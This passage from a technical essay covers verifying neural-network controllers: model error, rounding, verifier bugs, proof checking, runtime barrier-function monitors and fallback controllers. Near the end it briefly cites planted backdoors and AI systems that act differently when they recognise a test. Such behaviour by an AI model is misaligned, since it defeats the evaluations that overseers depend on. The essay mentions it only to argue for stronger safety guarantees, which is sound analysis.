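Here N is the trained network, c is the limit on the action, and u* is the action that holds the system at the target x*. At x = x*, the two network terms cancel, so the output is u* for any weights.

The formula is accurate only if u* is, and u* comes from the model. In the full quadrotor model, each rotor must carry a quarter of the weight, so u* is 0.486 × 9.81/4, or about 1.19. If the real drone is 5 percent heavier, each rotor needs about 1.25, and a controller that is correct for the model lets the drone sink below the target.

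### The exported controller

The network that a verifier checks may also differ from the one that runs. According to *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), verifiers usually work on an exported copy of the trained network. Some export tools run the program once and record the operations it performs. Suppose a controller switches to a backup rule when a pendulum's angle is large. If the recorded run used a small angle, the exported copy may not contain the backup rule, and a proof about the copy would not cover that rule. The copy and the original may also order or scale the inputs differently.

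TorchLean reduces this risk by using one definition of the network, written in Lean, for both running and verifying it. Some gaps remain. For instance, the proof does not cover the fast routines that run on graphics cards.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Most proofs treat the controller's arithmetic as exact, but processors round the results. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds to 2⁵³. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the result is 1. A neural network computes many long sums, and the order in which it adds the terms can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes at once. With parallel processing, the order can change from one run to the next.

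Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a verifier can be sound for the exact network but not for the deployed one. Interval arithmetic on 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, evaluated from left to right, gives exactly 1, the correct sum. A processor that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ instead returns 0, outside the verified range. They prove that the same problem affects more advanced methods, including linear bound propagation.

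Szász and colleagues also tested several well-known verifiers on networks they had designed to expose the problem. Every verifier accepted some property that the deployed network could violate. Because the networks were designed for this purpose, the result does not show how often the problem arises in ordinary ones.

If the order of operations, precision and rounding rules are fixed and known, a verifier that follows the same steps can give sound bounds for the deployed network. These conditions should be easier to meet for a small controller on a single processor than for a large network on a graphics card. If the order is unknown, finding the order that gives the lowest result may be very hard. For example, adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result.

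### Bounding the rounding error

A verifier that can bound the rounding error for every order of summation does not need to find the worst one. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) does this for classifiers, networks that assign each input to a class. Whatever the order, the rounding error in a sum of n products is at most about n times u times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. In the example above, n is 3 and the absolute values add up to about 2⁵⁴, so the bound is about 6, which covers both 0 and 1.

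Murray carries this bound through the network one layer at a time, adding each layer's rounding error to the error from earlier layers. The usual certificate for a classifier resembles the covering argument. The class cannot change within distance r of an input if the margin, which is the winning class's lead over its closest rival, exceeds Lr. This argument fails for the computed network, which has no Lipschitz constant because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the exact network's constant and requires the margin to exceed Lr plus the rounding bounds for both inputs.

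The stricter test certifies fewer inputs. The table shows the share of test inputs certified in single precision on four of the six networks. The last column uses a tighter bound on the rounding error, obtained by running the same network in double precision.

| Network's task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With double-precision run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
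| Clothing images (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Particle physics data (HIGGS) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

In half precision, the method certified nothing.

The danger seems small for ordinary trained networks. Murray searched for false certificates on three image classifiers and found them only for distances of about two millionths or less, and none at the distances normally used for these networks. But after Murray altered the weights to make rounding errors larger, at least 7.9 percent of one classifier's certificates were false at the normal distance. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish these cases.

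Murray's results do not cover closed loops, but a similar bound on a controller's output could be treated as model error. Suppose rounding changes the action by at most η, and the next state changes by at most K times any change in the action. The condition for a Lyapunov function then becomes m > L(e + Kη). With L = 2, K = 1 and η = 0.00001, rounding uses 0.00002 of the slack. In the one-dimensional example, that matters only within about 0.0075 of the target. In a well-behaved controller, model error will usually be a larger problem than rounding.

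### Rounding in the verifier

Rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic can also invalidate a proof. A computed lower bound of 10⁻⁹ on the slack does not show that the slack is positive if rounding could have changed the bound by 10⁻⁷. Careful interval programs avoid this by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up.

Sum-of-squares solvers need a different correction because they find the matrix W only approximately. The polynomial p(x) then differs slightly from m(x)ᵀWm(x), where m(x) is the vector of products of state variables. Suppose p(x) = m(x)ᵀ(W + E)m(x) for a symmetric matrix E whose entries are at most ρ in absolute value. If m(x) has k entries, adding E can lower the smallest eigenvalue of W by at most kρ. So if that eigenvalue is at least kρ, the polynomial is a sum of squares. With k = 10 and ρ = 10⁻⁸, an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁷ is enough, provided that both the eigenvalue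 and ρ were computed with rigorous bounds.

### Faults in verifiers

Even a verifier with a sound method can have bugs in its code, which are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to difficult problems. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by training 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that strong gradient searches failed to find. Any verifier that reports "verified" on one of these problems is wrong.

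The verifiers alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT each accepted false properties on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their averages. Both relied on the same software library, which assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap and gave wrong bounds when they did. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. A third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, accepted 29 false properties across three networks, and the cause is unknown.

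Two verifiers that agree may therefore share a mistake. The results are more reassuring for controllers, which usually have simpler networks. None of the verifiers accepted a false property on the four fully connected networks, which contained 31 of the planted counterexamples.

In the competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, searches by sampling and can report that no violation exists without proving it, an answer its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers counted 437 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for this tool. A long-term goal of the competition is to require verifiers to produce proofs.

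### Proofs that a second program can check

Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a claim that none exists needs a longer record. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes one common format for this record, a tree that reproduces the verifier's case splits, with a list of multipliers for each bound the verifier derived.

The linear bounds computed earlier for the one-dimensional example show how multipliers work. On the interval from 0.5 to 1, the slack satisfies s ≥ 0.804x − 0.378, and x ≥ 0.5. A checker can multiply the second inequality by 0.804 and add it to the first, which shows that s is at least 0.02. The checker only has to do this arithmetic and confirm that the cases cover the whole region, regardless of how the verifier found the multiplier.

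Such a checker can be much simpler than a verifier built for speed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that people then have to trust the checker instead of the verifier. Marabou has a built-in checker, but it uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors too. Another team wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a language that also supports proofs about programs, so that they could prove the checker sound. George and colleagues have Lean check the results of outside verifiers before accepting them.

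Murray's work illustrates how far machine-checked proof currently extends. The Rocq proof assistant, a program similar to Lean, has checked the theory but not the Python program that issues the certificates. Even a fully checked proof would not reveal a wrong model or a wrong condition, because the checker takes both as given.

### What tests on the machine can expose

The wrong resting state is the easiest of these faults to find. Evaluating the controller at the target takes one calculation, and starting the real machine there also tests whether the model has the right holding action.

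A test can also refute an assumed bound e on model error by finding a single transition whose error exceeds e after allowing for sensor noise. Tests cannot confirm the bound at states the machine has not visited, and the system may change later (see "Testing a candidate while the controller runs").

Engineers can check for export and rounding errors by giving the deployed program and the verified copy the same inputs and comparing their outputs. This exposes a missing backup rule if one of the inputs would trigger it. It also measures ordinary rounding errors, but may miss those caused by an order of operations that rarely occurs.

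Bugs in the verifier are the hardest to expose this way. If a bug hides a small set of violating states, the machine may never enter that set during testing. When V rises on the machine, engineers can narrow the cause by computing the slack at that state from the formulas. If the slack is negative, the verifier accepted a false statement or checked a different one. If it is positive, they can compare the action the machine took with the one the formula gives. A mismatch suggests a fault in the software or the sensors, and a match suggests a fault in the model.

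## Testing a candidate while the controller runs

Engineers can also check a candidate during operation, on the states the system visits or is about to visit. One method proves the inequality only for the states the system could reach in the next few seconds. Another, meant for noisy systems, tracks how the barrier function B changes along a run and raises an alarm when B rises more than would be plausible if the inequality held.

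### Proving the inequality a few seconds ahead

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe a monitor that repeats three steps each time it observes the state:

1. **Predict.** From the model and the known limits on the controller's output, it computes a set that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen time.
2. **Check.** A sound verifier tries to prove the inequality over that set.
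3. **Fall back.** If the proof fails, the monitor issues a warning and can hand control to a backup.

The warning has to come early enough for the backup to act. If the backup needs h seconds and the monitor observes the state every ε seconds, each check must cover the next h + 2ε seconds and finish within ε seconds. A check that starts at time t gives its result by t + ε, and the monitor uses that result until the next one arrives, by t + 2ε at the latest. The old result still covers h seconds at that point. With ε = 0.1 and h = 2, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds.

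The prediction needs only the limits on the controller's output, not the controller's formula. But the inequality also contains the controller's action, so if the controller is unknown, the check has to succeed for every permitted action, rather than for at least one as a control barrier function requires.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another one, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. They used four barrier networks. Verifying the whole function in advance took 50 and 253 seconds for the two smallest, which both passed. The verifier refuted the largest, with 16 layers, in 6 seconds and gave no answer within two hours for one with 8 layers. They then ran the monitor on 323 trajectories from random starts. It gave no warnings for the two proven functions. For the other two, the number of trajectories with a warning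 depended on how far ahead it looked:

| Look-ahead | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 | 5 |
| 8 s | 26 | 31 |
| 12 s | 63 | 68 |
| 16 s | 113 | 124 |
| 20 s | 164 | 181 |

With a look-ahead of 4 seconds, the refuted 16-layer function passed on 318 of the 323 trajectories, so an invalid candidate can still support a claim about the next few seconds. A warning doesn't prove that there is a violation on the trajectory itself, because the violation may be at a state in the predicted set that the system never reaches. That set grows with the look-ahead.

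The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, well within the control interval. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, and an average can't show that. The guarantee also depends on the model and the stated limits. Henzinger and colleagues add that the backup may not react in time if the system is already close to leaving the safe set.

### Betting against a stochastic barrier function

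The stochastic barrier condition limits only the expected value of B at the next state, so in a noisy system B can rise by chance, and a single rise is not a counterexample. Cao and colleagues propose a monitor that adds up the rises and falls in B to measure the evidence against the condition. The monitor needs no model of the system.

The evidence M starts at 1. If δ is the rise in B over one step (negative if B falls), the monitor multiplies M by

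1 + λδ,

where λ ≥ 0 is a bet that the monitor fixes before it sees the next state. If the barrier condition holds, the expected rise is at most zero, so the expected factor is at most 1. The factor must also never be negative. Since B is never negative, it can't fall by more than its current value B(x), and a bet of at most 1/B(x) is small enough. The evidence is then a nonnegative supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies to it, as it did in the safety proof for stochastic barrier functions.

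The inequality has a short proof. Suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as M reaches 1/α, so that M stays fixed from then on. The expected value of M at any time T is still at most 1. If M has reached 1/α by time T with probability p, its expected value is at least p/α. So p/α ≤ 1, and p is at most α. This holds for every T, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 1/α gives a false alarm with probability at most α, however long the episode (one run of the system) lasts. M returns to 1 at the start of each episode, so over 1,000 episodes with α = 0.05, a valid barrier function could cause up to 50 false alarms on average.

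For example, if λ = 5 and B rises by 0.02 at every step, each factor is 1.1. With α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, so the alarm comes after 32 steps, since 1.1³¹ is about 19.2 and 1.1³² is about 21.1. If B started at 0.05, it has reached 0.69 by then, which is still below the value of 1 required outside the safe set.

The monitor can keep its bet at 5 only if B is known never to fall by more than 0.2 in one step. Otherwise, it has to lower its bet to 1/B(x) once B exceeds 0.2. The evidence would then reach only about 10 by the time B reaches 1, and the system could leave the safe set without an alarm.

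Noise slows the growth of evidence further. Suppose B rises by 0.12 or falls by 0.08 with equal probability, so the average rise is still 0.02. With λ = 5, a rise multiplies the evidence by 1.6 and a fall multiplies it by 0.6. A rise and a fall together multiply it by 0.96, so in a typical run the evidence shrinks towards zero. The best fixed bet is λ ≈ 2.1, and a typical run then takes about 147 steps to reach 20.

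Cao and colleagues therefore adjust the bet during the run. They set it to a sum of past changes in B divided by a sum of the squared changes, with less weight on older changes, and bet nothing when the recent trend is downward. Any such rule preserves the limit on false alarms as long as it uses only past observations and keeps the bet within the cap.

### Tests on valid and invalid barrier functions

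Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, with α = 0.05. Two of the four barrier functions were provably valid. For each of the other two, they found a state from which B rises in expectation.

| System | Barrier function | Starts with an alarm rate above 5% | Highest alarm rate from any start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-variable polynomial | valid | 0% | 0.9% |
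| Van der Pol oscillator | valid | 0% | 0% |
| The same oscillator, pushed from step 100 | invalid | 82% | 92% |
| Polynomial oscillator, learned controller | invalid | 79% | 96% |

The adaptive bet accounts for much of this. If the monitor always bets 1/B(x), the evidence is B at the current state divided by B at the starting state. With that rule, the alarm rate exceeded 5 percent for only 18 percent of starts on one invalid function and 24 percent on the other.

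### A robot arm with faulty commands

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a vision-language-action policy, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. The policy controlled a simulated arm in three tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. For each task, they trained a barrier function on 20 normal runs. They then introduced six faults, which rotated the commands or pushed the arm. They locked the arm's brakes at the first alarm.

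Alarms occurred in 137 of the 180 faulty runs and in none of the 30 normal runs. The stop reduced the number of faulty runs that left the box from 83 to 19. Evaluating the barrier function and updating the evidence took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average, while the policy issues a command every 50 milliseconds.

These results used α = 0.1, but the limit on false alarms was not 10 percent. To get earlier alarms, Cao and colleagues started the threshold at about 37 percent of 1/α and let it rise to 1/α by the last step, which raises the limit to 27 percent. They also tried a constant threshold and one that starts 55 times higher and falls:

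| Threshold early in the run | Limit on false alarms | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that left the box despite the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 27% | 76% | 11% |
| Constant | 10% | 73% | 22% |
| Higher | 10% | 35% | 36% |

The limits assume that the barrier condition holds in normal operation, which nobody proved for these trained functions. The direct evidence is 30 normal runs without an alarm, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence.

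### What a run without an alarm shows

Ville's inequality limits how often the monitor raises an alarm when the condition holds, but not how often it fails to raise one when the condition is violated. The barrier function for the polynomial oscillator is invalid from the start, yet the monitor never raised an alarm in runs of 100 steps, because it takes about 300 steps to accumulate enough evidence. In the 400-step runs with the higher early threshold, 42.9 percent left the safe set. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 22.7 percent, so more than half of the exits came without an earlier alarm.

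*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar betting monitor and measures how often it misses violations. In one test, a linear controller was weakened by 5 percent, which violated the required condition at every step. Three betting rules raised alarms in 19, 12 and 16 of 50 runs. When the controller was weakened by 20 percent, all three raised alarms in every run. In a system of water tanks where about 5.5 percent of the observed states violated the condition, none of the rules raised an alarm in 50 runs.

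A run with no alarm is still some evidence against a fault. Suppose an engineer thinks the weakened controller is equally likely to have the 5 percent fault or no fault. The best of the three rules misses the fault in 31 of 50 runs, so a run with no alarm lowers the probability of a fault from 50 percent to about 38 percent. For the tank fault, a run with no alarm barely changes the probability.

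Giacobbe and colleagues also prove how long a monitor must watch to detect a persistent violation. They divide each step's excess rise by a bound on how far it could fall, which gives a score of at least −1. If the score never exceeds 1 and its expected value is at least ε at every step, a monitor that bets ε/2 from the start raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − γ within

(8/ε²) ln(1/(αγ))

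steps. For α = γ = 0.05, that is about 4,800 steps when ε = 0.1 and 480,000 when ε = 0.01. The bound is cautious, and the monitors often need far fewer steps. A silent run of this length counts against a violation of that size at every visited state, but not against smaller or occasional ones.

No betting rule can detect a violation at states the system doesn't visit. In another example from the same work, a robot starts 10 units from its target and moves 0.01 units per step, forwards or backwards. The condition fails only on a slope between 3 and 7 units from the target. The robot needs at least 300 steps to reach the slope, so the first 300 observations contain no information about it. The same would be true of all the observations from a thousand runs if every run stopped before the slope.

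Limiting missed violations requires information about the faults. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) limits them with a calibrated threshold, but its bound includes a term for how much the faults in operation differ from those used for calibration.

### Why an alarm does not predict an accident

An alarm is evidence that B tends to rise along the run, but B can rise while the system is still far from any unsafe state. On the pushed Van der Pol oscillator, 47 percent of a million runs raised an alarm and none left the safe set. When a force of 10 newtons pushed the robot arm, 15 of 30 runs raised an alarm, though the arm never left the box even without the stop. The stop reduced the number of completed tasks from 12 to 10.

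An accident can also happen even when the barrier condition holds, because a valid B only limits the probability of leaving the safe set. Some faults also act too quickly to be detected in time. In several of the robot runs, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated.

### What the fallback must guarantee

An alarm protects the system only if a safe action follows. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that run-time protection needs a backup and a rule for switching to it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives two requirements for a backup controller. It must keep the system inside a known safe set forever once the system is there. It must also bring the system into the safe set from every state in a surrounding *recoverable set*, within a fixed time and without passing through an unsafe state.

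For a car approaching an obstacle, the final set could be the states in which the car is standing still in front of it. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, stopping takes 25 metres, so the car is recoverable only while the obstacle is more than 25 metres away. If the monitor decides every 0.1 seconds, it must switch at least 2 metres earlier. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this kind of margin, which depends on how fast the state can change and on the length of a time step.

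Accumulated evidence gives no such margin. At ten steps per second, the 32 steps in the earlier example take 3.2 seconds, during which the car travels 64 metres. A separate check must therefore ensure that the car can still stop, whether or not the evidence has reached its threshold.

Some engineers prove in advance that the backup controller works from every recoverable state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this with computing safe trajectories during operation and keeping the latest one ready. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that such run-time checks can replace the advance proof. The planned trajectory must end where the system can remain safely. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) distinguishes such a backup from a fallback, whose predicted path is safe for a limited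 time but may become unsafe afterwards.

The switching rule also affects whether the system can complete its task. In a simulated hallway with a moving obstacle, Kim, Menon and colleagues compared rules that used the same backup controller, which retreats into a side pocket. One rule let the main controller continue only if the robot could safely retreat after the next 0.1 seconds. Under this rule, the robot kept retreating and never reached the goal. Another rule also checked later switching times, up to ten seconds ahead. With it, the robot reached the goal, and the main controller was active 87.5 percent of the time.

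Both rules use a model to predict the retreat, and an alarm may mean that the model is wrong. If ice halves the car's braking, stopping takes 50 metres instead of 25. A switch to the backup timed for a dry road then comes too late, even though the proof about the backup was correct for the model. The backup's guarantee therefore has to cover the changed conditions that might cause the alarm.

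## Must a certificate be proven? The argument and the objections

Many authors call a learned function a certificate once it has done well in tests. The argument for requiring a proof has three premises:

1. The theorem that yields the guarantee assumes that the inequality holds at every state of a region.
2. A measurement shows that it holds at finitely many states, or on average over a distribution of states.
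3. Without a further proven fact, an inequality that holds at the tested states or on average may fail at some other state.

A measurement alone therefore does not give the guarantee. The system may still be safe, and the measurement may be good evidence that it is.

In *Correct-by-Learning Methods for Reliable Control*, Gao writes the whole task as one formula: there exist a function V and a controller g such that, for all states x, the conditions hold. Gao describes three projects. In the first, by Chang and colleagues, a solver handled the "for all" part. In the two later ones, the researchers replaced the solver with "sampling-based certification".

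Samples can support partial guarantees. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a network that estimates a system's state from its sensor readings. Its first stage makes a Lyapunov function decrease at sampled points, and under a smoothness assumption the decrease extends to a small neighbourhood of each point. These neighbourhoods may not cover the whole region, so this stage serves only as a starting point for a later one that aims at a proof. *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025) bounds how often a learned decay condition fails, but only for starting states drawn from one particular distribution.

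The third premise holds because tests can miss a narrow dip in the slack. A proven Lipschitz constant can rule out such dips, as can other facts about the slack. For example, if the slack is known to be a quadratic function of one variable, three exact measurements determine it everywhere. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) contains a similar theorem, which derives stability from an estimated decrease in V if that decrease outweighs stated bounds on the estimation errors. The guarantee therefore depends on those bounds being correct.

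### Functions that fail on a small set

The first premise is not true of every stability theorem. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, prove a result for continuous-time systems in which V may rise at some states. Choose two levels c₁ < c₂ and a rate a > 0, and let D be the set of states where V lies between c₁ and c₂. The target lies outside D. Call a state in D bad if its slack is aV(x) or less. This includes states where V falls, but too slowly. The theorem has these conditions:

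- D is closed and bounded, and the velocity f and the gradient of V have Lipschitz constants there;
- f is not zero anywhere in D;
- V never rises at a rate of ac₁ or more in D;
- each connected piece of the bad set has volume at most ε, where ε is below a threshold that depends on the other constants.

Suppose V starts below c₂ − hε^(1/n) − gε, where n is the number of state variables and g and h are known constants. Then V never exceeds c₂, and after a finite time it stays at or below c₁ + hε^(1/n) + gε. The conclusion is weaker than Lyapunov's, because the system reaches a neighbourhood of the target but may not converge to it.

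The proof depends on how much space a violation takes up. The slack has a Lipschitz constant, so any state where V rises is surrounded by a ball of bad states. As the system moves through such states, the ball around it sweeps out a tube, which must fit inside the bad set. The system has a minimum speed, so it soon leaves a small bad set. V is falling when the system enters and leaves the tube, and it can't rise enough in between to cancel the fall.

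The paper's example is a two-variable system that spirals towards the origin, with V equal to the squared distance from the origin. The region D is the ring between distances 0.7 and 1. Inside a disc of radius 0.01 centred at (0.8, 0), the inward motion weakens and, at the disc's centre, turns slightly outward, so V is not a Lyapunov function. The disc has area 0.000314, and the theorem allows up to 0.000386. (The paper prints 0.000395, the larger of two limits, although its definition calls for the smaller.) By the theorem's formula, the system ends up within about 0.715 of the origin. It actually converges to the origin, because V keeps falling at distances below 0.7.

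So the theorem replaces one claim about every state with several others. Someone must prove a minimum speed, a limit on how fast V can rise, and the Lipschitz constants. They must also bound the size of the bad set, which a measured estimate does not do. Random sampling can give this bound with a stated confidence, but it may take many samples. In the example, the disc fills 0.0196 percent of the ring and the limit is 0.0241 percent. Telling these apart with a one-in-a-million chance of a false claim takes about 2.6 million samples.

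The theorem's advantage over an ordinary proof can also be small. In the example, a single state where V rises, well inside the ring, implies a bad set of area at least 0.000087. If the bad set is smaller than that, V falls everywhere in the ring's interior and the ordinary theorem is enough. The new theorem therefore helps only when the bad set's area is between 0.000087 and 0.000386. With the same constants and six state variables, its limit is at most 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, but a state where V rises implies a bad set of at least 1.1 × 10⁻¹³, so the theorem allows no such state. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky describe their limit as rather conservative, and a sharper analysis might allow a larger bad set.

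Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, apply the theorem to controllers trained by trial and error, without access to the system's equations. They accept that sampling cannot certify a true Lyapunov function, and look for the bad set instead. They divide the space into cells and test the centre of each. They use a Lipschitz constant to choose the cell size, so if that constant is an estimate, the size of the bad set is also an estimate.

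Their statement of the theorem also omits the condition that f is never zero. Suppose a system heads straight for the origin but slows to a stop at (0.8, 0). V never rises and the bad set may be tiny, but if the system starts at (0.9, 0), it never gets past 0.8. The theorem's limit has the minimum speed as a factor, so the limit here is zero and the theorem does not apply. A user who checked only that the bad set looked small would miss this.

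*Safe and Stable Control via Lyapunov-Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) uses learning theory to bound the volume of the violating set. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so nobody can use it to calculate whether a given function qualifies. The paper's stability theorem assumes that the volume is small.

Another relaxation lets V rise for a while, provided it soon returns to a low enough value. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) shows that for suitable systems any norm, including ordinary distance from the target, satisfies a weak version of this condition. V then doesn't need to be trained, but the tester still has to establish the condition throughout a region. The paper estimates how many samples this takes when the goal is to get near the target rather than exactly to it.

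### A proof about the model or statistics from the machine

Some engineers accept the argument but doubt that it matters much, because a proof about a poor model may be less informative about a machine than a good set of test runs.

*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) trained neural controllers for model quadrotors and checked the Lyapunov conditions with a solver that treats the linear pieces of a network as separate cases. Suppose an engineer has a certificate of this kind for a small drone that has to return to hovering after a disturbance. The engineer also flies the real drone 300 times from randomly drawn starting states, and it returns to hovering every time.

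The certificate shows that the model converges from every state in a region, including states never tested in flight. The real drone may still fail to converge, because the model may leave out air drag, a draining battery or the delay before a rotor changes speed.

The flights show, with 95 percent confidence, that the real drone fails in at most 1 percent of flights like these. This bound includes the effects of drag, battery and rotor delay. But the drone might always fail from some rare starting state, and the flights provide no evidence about how often it fails in stronger wind or with a heavier load.

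The engineer can combine the two. The certificate tolerates a certain amount of model error, and the engineer can measure the actual error from the flight logs. If it stayed within the tolerance on all 300 flights, then with 95 percent confidence it does so on at least 99 percent of similar flights, and on those the proof applies to the real drone. This limits failures to 1 percent, the same figure as before, so the proof does not improve the statistics for flights like the tested ones.

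The proof helps with flights beyond those tested. If the model error depends on the battery and the weather but hardly on the starting state, the tested tolerance also applies to starting states that the flights rarely covered. The engineer also knows which quantity to watch during operation. But if the model is so poor that the error exceeds the tolerance on most flights, the proof shows nothing about the drone, and the flights are the better evidence. The objection is right about such cases, but it does not refute the third premise, since 300 successful flights do not show that the drone recovers from every state either.

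### Two meanings of "certificate"

In control theory, a certificate in the strict sense is a function that proves a property of a system, although Dawson and colleagues also describe learned certificates as "concise, data-driven proofs". In machine learning, a certificate is often a number computed from data, with a theorem that the number is a valid bound with high probability. The theorem is proven, but it is about the procedure that produced the number.

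Herceg (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control*, uses the word in the second sense. PAC-Bayes theory deals with a probability distribution over controllers. The engineer picks one distribution, the prior, before seeing any data and another, the posterior, afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the bound has the form

expected cost ≤ average cost on the data + penalty.

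The penalty grows with the distance between the two distributions and shrinks with more data. It discourages fitting the controller too closely to a small sample.

Herceg applies this to linear systems with normally distributed disturbances and a cost that is quadratic in the states and actions. The cost is convex in the chosen coordinates, so the cost of the average controller is no higher than the average cost of the controllers. An engineer can deploy that one controller instead of drawing one at random, with an adjustment when the bound is computed from data. On a simulated double integrator with little data, this led to lower costs on new disturbances than optimising a single controller directly.

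The certificate limits only the expected cost, so rare disasters are still possible. If the expected cost is at most 5, the probability that a single run's cost reaches 500 could still be as high as 1 percent.

Randomized smoothing, a method for image classifiers, falls between the two meanings. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described it in 2019 in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common class. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within distance

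σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the distance is 1.16.

This works for the same reason as the covering argument. Averaging over noise limits how fast the probability of each class can change from one image to the next, whatever the original network does. This limit is the proven fact that the third premise requires. Only p has to be estimated from samples. If the network assigns the same class to all 100,000 noisy copies, then with 99.9 percent confidence p is at least 0.99993, and the distance is about 1.9. The result is a high-confidence worst-case bound around one image. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and each new image needs its own samples.

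| Certificate | What it limits | Where it holds | What any probability refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven Lyapunov or barrier function, no noise | change in V or B | every state of a region, for a stated model | none |
| PAC-Bayes bound | expected cost | average over disturbances | draw of the data |
| Randomized smoothing | change of class | every image within a distance of one image | draw of the noise samples |

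Both conventions are reasonable within their own fields, but the word "certified" alone is too vague when readers may come from either. "Certified safe with 99.9 percent confidence" could mean that every state is safe unless the test draw was unlucky, that 99.9 percent of states satisfy an inequality, or that each run stays safe with probability 0.999. To separate these meanings, authors have to say whether the bound covers every state, a fraction of states or an average, and which random draw the confidence refers to. They also have to say whether the claim is about a model or a machine, and which constants they proved and which they estimated.

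### Policies that act on images or language

A certificate for a drone starts from a short list of state variables. For a robot that acts on camera images, the state would have to include everything that can affect those images, such as the position of every object in the room, the lighting and the people walking past. For a chatbot, the state would include the person reading the answer. Nobody can yet write down either state space, a model of how it changes, or the inequality to prove.

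The requirement itself may also be hard to define. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never enter a conference room while the room is occupied. In a simulated building, each state has a label for whether the room is occupied. If the robot relies on a camera instead, someone first has to define which images show an occupied room. Cao and colleagues avoided such definitions by using a trained barrier function to monitor a vision-language-action policy, but nobody has proved that the function satisfies its condition.

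*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of safety-critical AI systems should still have to provide a quantitative guarantee. Its proposal has three parts, which resemble those of a barrier proof. A world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, as F does for a controller. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model.

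Their main argument is that testing cannot rule out rare or hidden failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Testers may also miss a deliberately planted backdoor, and a system that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4 percent per decade after engineers understood the theory better. This example supports using good models, but it doesn't show that proofs are necessary, since bridge builders rely on calculations with safety margins and on tests of materials.

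Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can provide a limited guarantee. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the zero-failure bound, this claim has only 63 percent confidence, and reaching 95 percent would take three million miles without an intervention. The claim also assumes that conditions stay the same, but human drivers might, for instance, drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

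Their definition of a guarantee includes a proof that nothing goes wrong, a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, and even an estimate that approaches the right answer as computing time increases. Such an estimate can be far off when the computation stops. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and consider only the top three strong. Level 8 gives a known bound on how much remains unchecked after a finite time, level 9 a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 a proof short enough for people to check.

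### Objections to guaranteed safe AI

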